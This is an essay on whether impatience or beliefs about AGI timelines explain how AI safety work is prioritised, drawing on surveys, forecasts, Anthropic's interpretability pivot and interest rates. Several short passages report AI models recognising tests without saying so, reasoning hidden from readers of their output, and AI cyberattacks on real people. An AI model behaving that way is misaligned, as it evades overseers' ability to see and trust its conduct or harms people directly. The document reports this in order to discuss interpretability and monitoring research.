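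I would not read too much precision into the survey. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and its designers warn that wording can change answers enormously. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

 Part of the spread is therefore noise, and noise doesn't steer a budget in any consistent direction.

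Part of the disagreement may also come from ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and concluded that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues' respondents tended to give higher estimates if they had thought more about AI risk, though people who already worry may simply think about it more. Information about AI could narrow this kind of disagreement, but it couldn't settle how much to value welfare in 2056.

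Beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, meaning one that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These estimates differ by a factor of more than twelve, while using a discount rate of 2% instead of 15% changes the present value of a harm four years away by a factor of only 1.6. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

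Jones's assumptions about what safety work achieves also differ more than twentyfold from those of Shulman and Thornley. Limited liability for a very large disaster can lead a company to count only a tenth as much of the harm as it otherwise would, at any discount rate.

Beliefs about risk seem to affect where effort goes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he had concluded that current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, roughly a sevenfold fall. To reduce the weight of a harm five years away by as much, someone who discounted at 2% a year would have to switch to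 about 50%. Two people do not show what the field as a whole is doing, but I know of no researcher who has left because of a new discount rate.

### Work that takes years to pay off

A high discount rate counts most heavily against work that takes a long time to help, such as training researchers, developing basic theory and building institutions. Expecting AGI to arrive soon also counts against this work. The waiting times in this table are rough assumptions. The last two columns give the chance that AGI has not arrived by the time the work is ready, assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival.

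| Work | Wait | Weight at 2% | Weight at 15% | AGI median 2050 | AGI median 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or fix for a current model | 1 year | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Training a researcher | 4 years | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Basic theory or a new institution | 10 years | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The 15% column and the 2030 column are nearly the same. A patient funder who expects AGI around 2030 will neglect basic theory slightly more than an impatient one who expects it around 2050, since their combined weights are 0.15 and 0.19, respectively. An outsider who sees a funder paying only for quick tests can't tell whether that funder is impatient or expects AGI soon.

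It is also unclear how much of the field's effort goes to quick work. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of safety funding, staff or papers by how soon the work is expected to be useful. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) comes closest, but it sorts the field by research agenda. A single agenda can contain both a monitor meant for next spring and a theory meant for the next decade, so counting staff by agenda wouldn't show how many work on each timescale.

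In Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Some may expect the work to be easier later, others may doubt that it can succeed, and a few may give less weight to the future. The survey results don't distinguish between these reasons. Most respondents (70%) wanted society to give safety research more priority, but respondents were split on the pace of AI progress, with 35% preferring it slower and 38% faster.

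### Why did Anthropic's interpretability team change course?

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts that people could understand. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it continues some basic science of how models think and generalise. This shift looks like what a high discount rate would produce.

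But a constant discount rate can't explain a change of plan. For discounting to be the cause, the team would have had to become less patient during the year. Anthropic's stock market listing is an unlikely reason for that, because Lindsey describes a shift over the past year and the company filed to sell shares only in October.

The research did change, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes. In 2023 researchers found that combinations of neurons seemed to stand for recognisable concepts, raising hopes that they could map a whole model this way. By 2024 and 2025, different teams got different maps of the same model, and tools built on the maps, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods. Lindsey likewise says that a complete account has proved difficult.

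Meanwhile, a less ambitious method started to work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A better reconstruction shows that the description carries more information about the activity, but not that it explains the activity faithfully. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped to reveal cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

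The need for such tools also grew. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people catch less by reading what a model writes than they used to. Lindsey also points to incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and companies, after which investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking".

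A rough calculation shows how these explanations compare. Say that a monitor takes one year to build and a full account of a model takes eight. The seven extra years mean that the full account must be 1.6 times as useful to be equally attractive at a 7% discount rate, about what Anthropic's investors require after inflation. A median forecast of AGI in 2030 raises the bar by a factor of 3.4. If researchers also cut their estimate of the chance that the full account will succeed from 50% to 10%, that raises it fivefold. (The last figure is invented, and Lindsey gives no such estimate.)

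Research results and new needs therefore explain the change best. Forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon probably contributed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had earlier expressed a worry about timing, describing interpretability as something that might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. There is little evidence that impatience played a part. However, the team's stated reasons were published by its employer, and a team under pressure to help with product releases could have given the same ones.

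The forecasts are open to dispute. An 18-month horizon ends in mid-2028, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median forecasts for AGI of 2050 and 2047. Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which experts and superforecasters both considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039, so their overall chance of AGI by then is about 20%. Anyone who shares that view should expect an eight-year project to finish in time and has no reason to drop it merely because it is slow.

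The panel has been too cautious about near-term progress, though. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours. The panel's milestone is also demanding, since a majority of panellists must agree that AGI exists and it must cost at most five times as much as human labour, so a team can reasonably prepare for danger well before then.

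Whether the change distorts the field depends on who carries on the slower work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. In a talk about the move, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader also cited research as an influence, including Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew when it was being tested. If several large teams move for the same good reasons, each may be right about where to put its next researcher while the field ends up with too few people on basic questions.

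One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come from planning backwards from a use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The warning is fair, but famous successes are a biased sample, and Newton was not working to a deadline. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the point more usefully, arguing that people who prefer to wait and see about theory should hope that someone else pursues it now.

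The long-term interpretability programme may continue elsewhere, with better prospects than it seemed to have a year ago. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, announced that most neurons in large language models have one main function after all. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary audit of one open model in which this was true of roughly 90% of the units Goodfire counted. He considers the result important but greatly overstated by some people, and doesn't think it means anyone will soon solve interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. On this evidence the field seems to be dividing the work more than neglecting the long-term half, but that could change if OpenAI turned Goodfire's researchers towards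 its own short-term needs.

### What interest rates show

Another place to look for impatience is in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

The reasoning extends the Ramsey rule. Lenders who expect to be much richer demand a higher return, and so do lenders who may not live to spend the money. With M for the yearly hazard of extinction, the real rate is approximately

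r = δ + M + ηg

A pure time preference of 0.5%, growth of 1.5% and an η of 1 give a discount rate of 2%. Expected growth of 10% would raise the rate to 10.5%, while adding an extinction hazard of 5% a year to the original 2% would raise it to 7%.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or the market is badly wrong. Rates are still too low to change that conclusion. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom put the safe real return at 2%.

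To show how much a low rate rules out, the next table uses the numbers above to calculate the real rate on a thirty-year loan. The table is an illustration, not a result from the paper. The loan's price is an average over possible futures, and those in which people survive and stay relatively poor contribute most to it.

| What investors expect | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2.0% |
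| 5% chance of extinction within thirty years | 2.2% |
| 20% chance of extinction within thirty years | 2.7% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% in ten years | 2.6% |
| 50% chance that growth jumps to 10% in ten years | 3.8% |
| Certainty that growth jumps to 10% in ten years | 7.7% |

A low interest rate is strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence about whether they give it a one-in-five chance, because nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the rate would be without AI. The extinction risk that the median AI researcher reports would have a barely noticeable effect on the rate. If investors believed there was a 25% chance of extinction within three years, the effect would be easy to see, because it should add almost ten percentage points to the rate on a three-year loan.

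One objection to the theory itself, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them. But if it produced new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save for them, and interest rates could fall.

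A disaster with survivors would also lower rates, for the same reason that Freeman and Groom subtracted half a point from theirs. If η is 1.25, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves incomes lowers the safe rate by about 1.4 points, while a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point. If investors feared both, the rate could stay almost unchanged.

People who expect the world to end also probably don't borrow heavily to enjoy themselves first. Most would still want savings in case they were wrong, and a bank wouldn't lend much to someone who planned not to repay.

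*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason to expect an even larger rise in rates. In its model, AI takes over workers' labour, and the share of this automated labour that each household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to be rich at that moment, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If the model is right, today's rates are stronger evidence that few investors expect such a change soon, though not that those investors are correct.

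At a safe interest rate of 2%, a harm five years away keeps 91% of its weight. If society spent little on AI risk because savers were impatient, the safe rate should be far higher than it is. Companies face a higher cost of capital, but much of the difference compensates investors for risk. Low rates are more consistent with investors not expecting an AI catastrophe, or knowing that a bond can't protect them from one.

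### Telling impatience from belief

Take a project that would be ready in t years. Let p be the estimated chance of the disaster, e the share of that chance the project would remove, h the yearly chance that AGI arrives and makes the project useless, and r the discount rate. The project's value is proportional to

p × e × [(1 − h)/(1 + r)]^t

Raising p increases the value of fast and slow projects in the same proportion, so it affects the size of a safety budget more than its mix. Raising either h or r shifts the mix towards fast projects. Because h and r appear only in the ratio (1 − h)/(1 + r), we can't infer them separately from a funder's past choices. A funder with an h of 13% and an r of 2% will make the same choices as one with an h of zero and an r of about 17%.

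Researchers would therefore need to ask for forecasts and preferences separately. They could offer grant-makers a choice between preventing 100 deaths in 2031 and 150 in 2041, with both outcomes certain and the victims equally well off. Anyone who chooses the earlier date has an annual discount rate above 4.1%, whatever they think about AI. The same people could then give their forecasts for AGI and estimate how much each kind of safety work would help.

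A second check would be to track changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel some questions repeatedly, and a similar panel of funders could show whether slow projects gain money when AGI forecasts move later. If they didn't, impatience would be a more likely explanation.

Both checks need records that few organisations seem to publish. Before learning the result of each grant or project, a funder would record when it expected the work to bring benefits and how likely it was to succeed. Companies could do the same with computing power. Anthropic has already labelled a week of its research computing as safety or capability work, and could add to each label the date it expects benefits.
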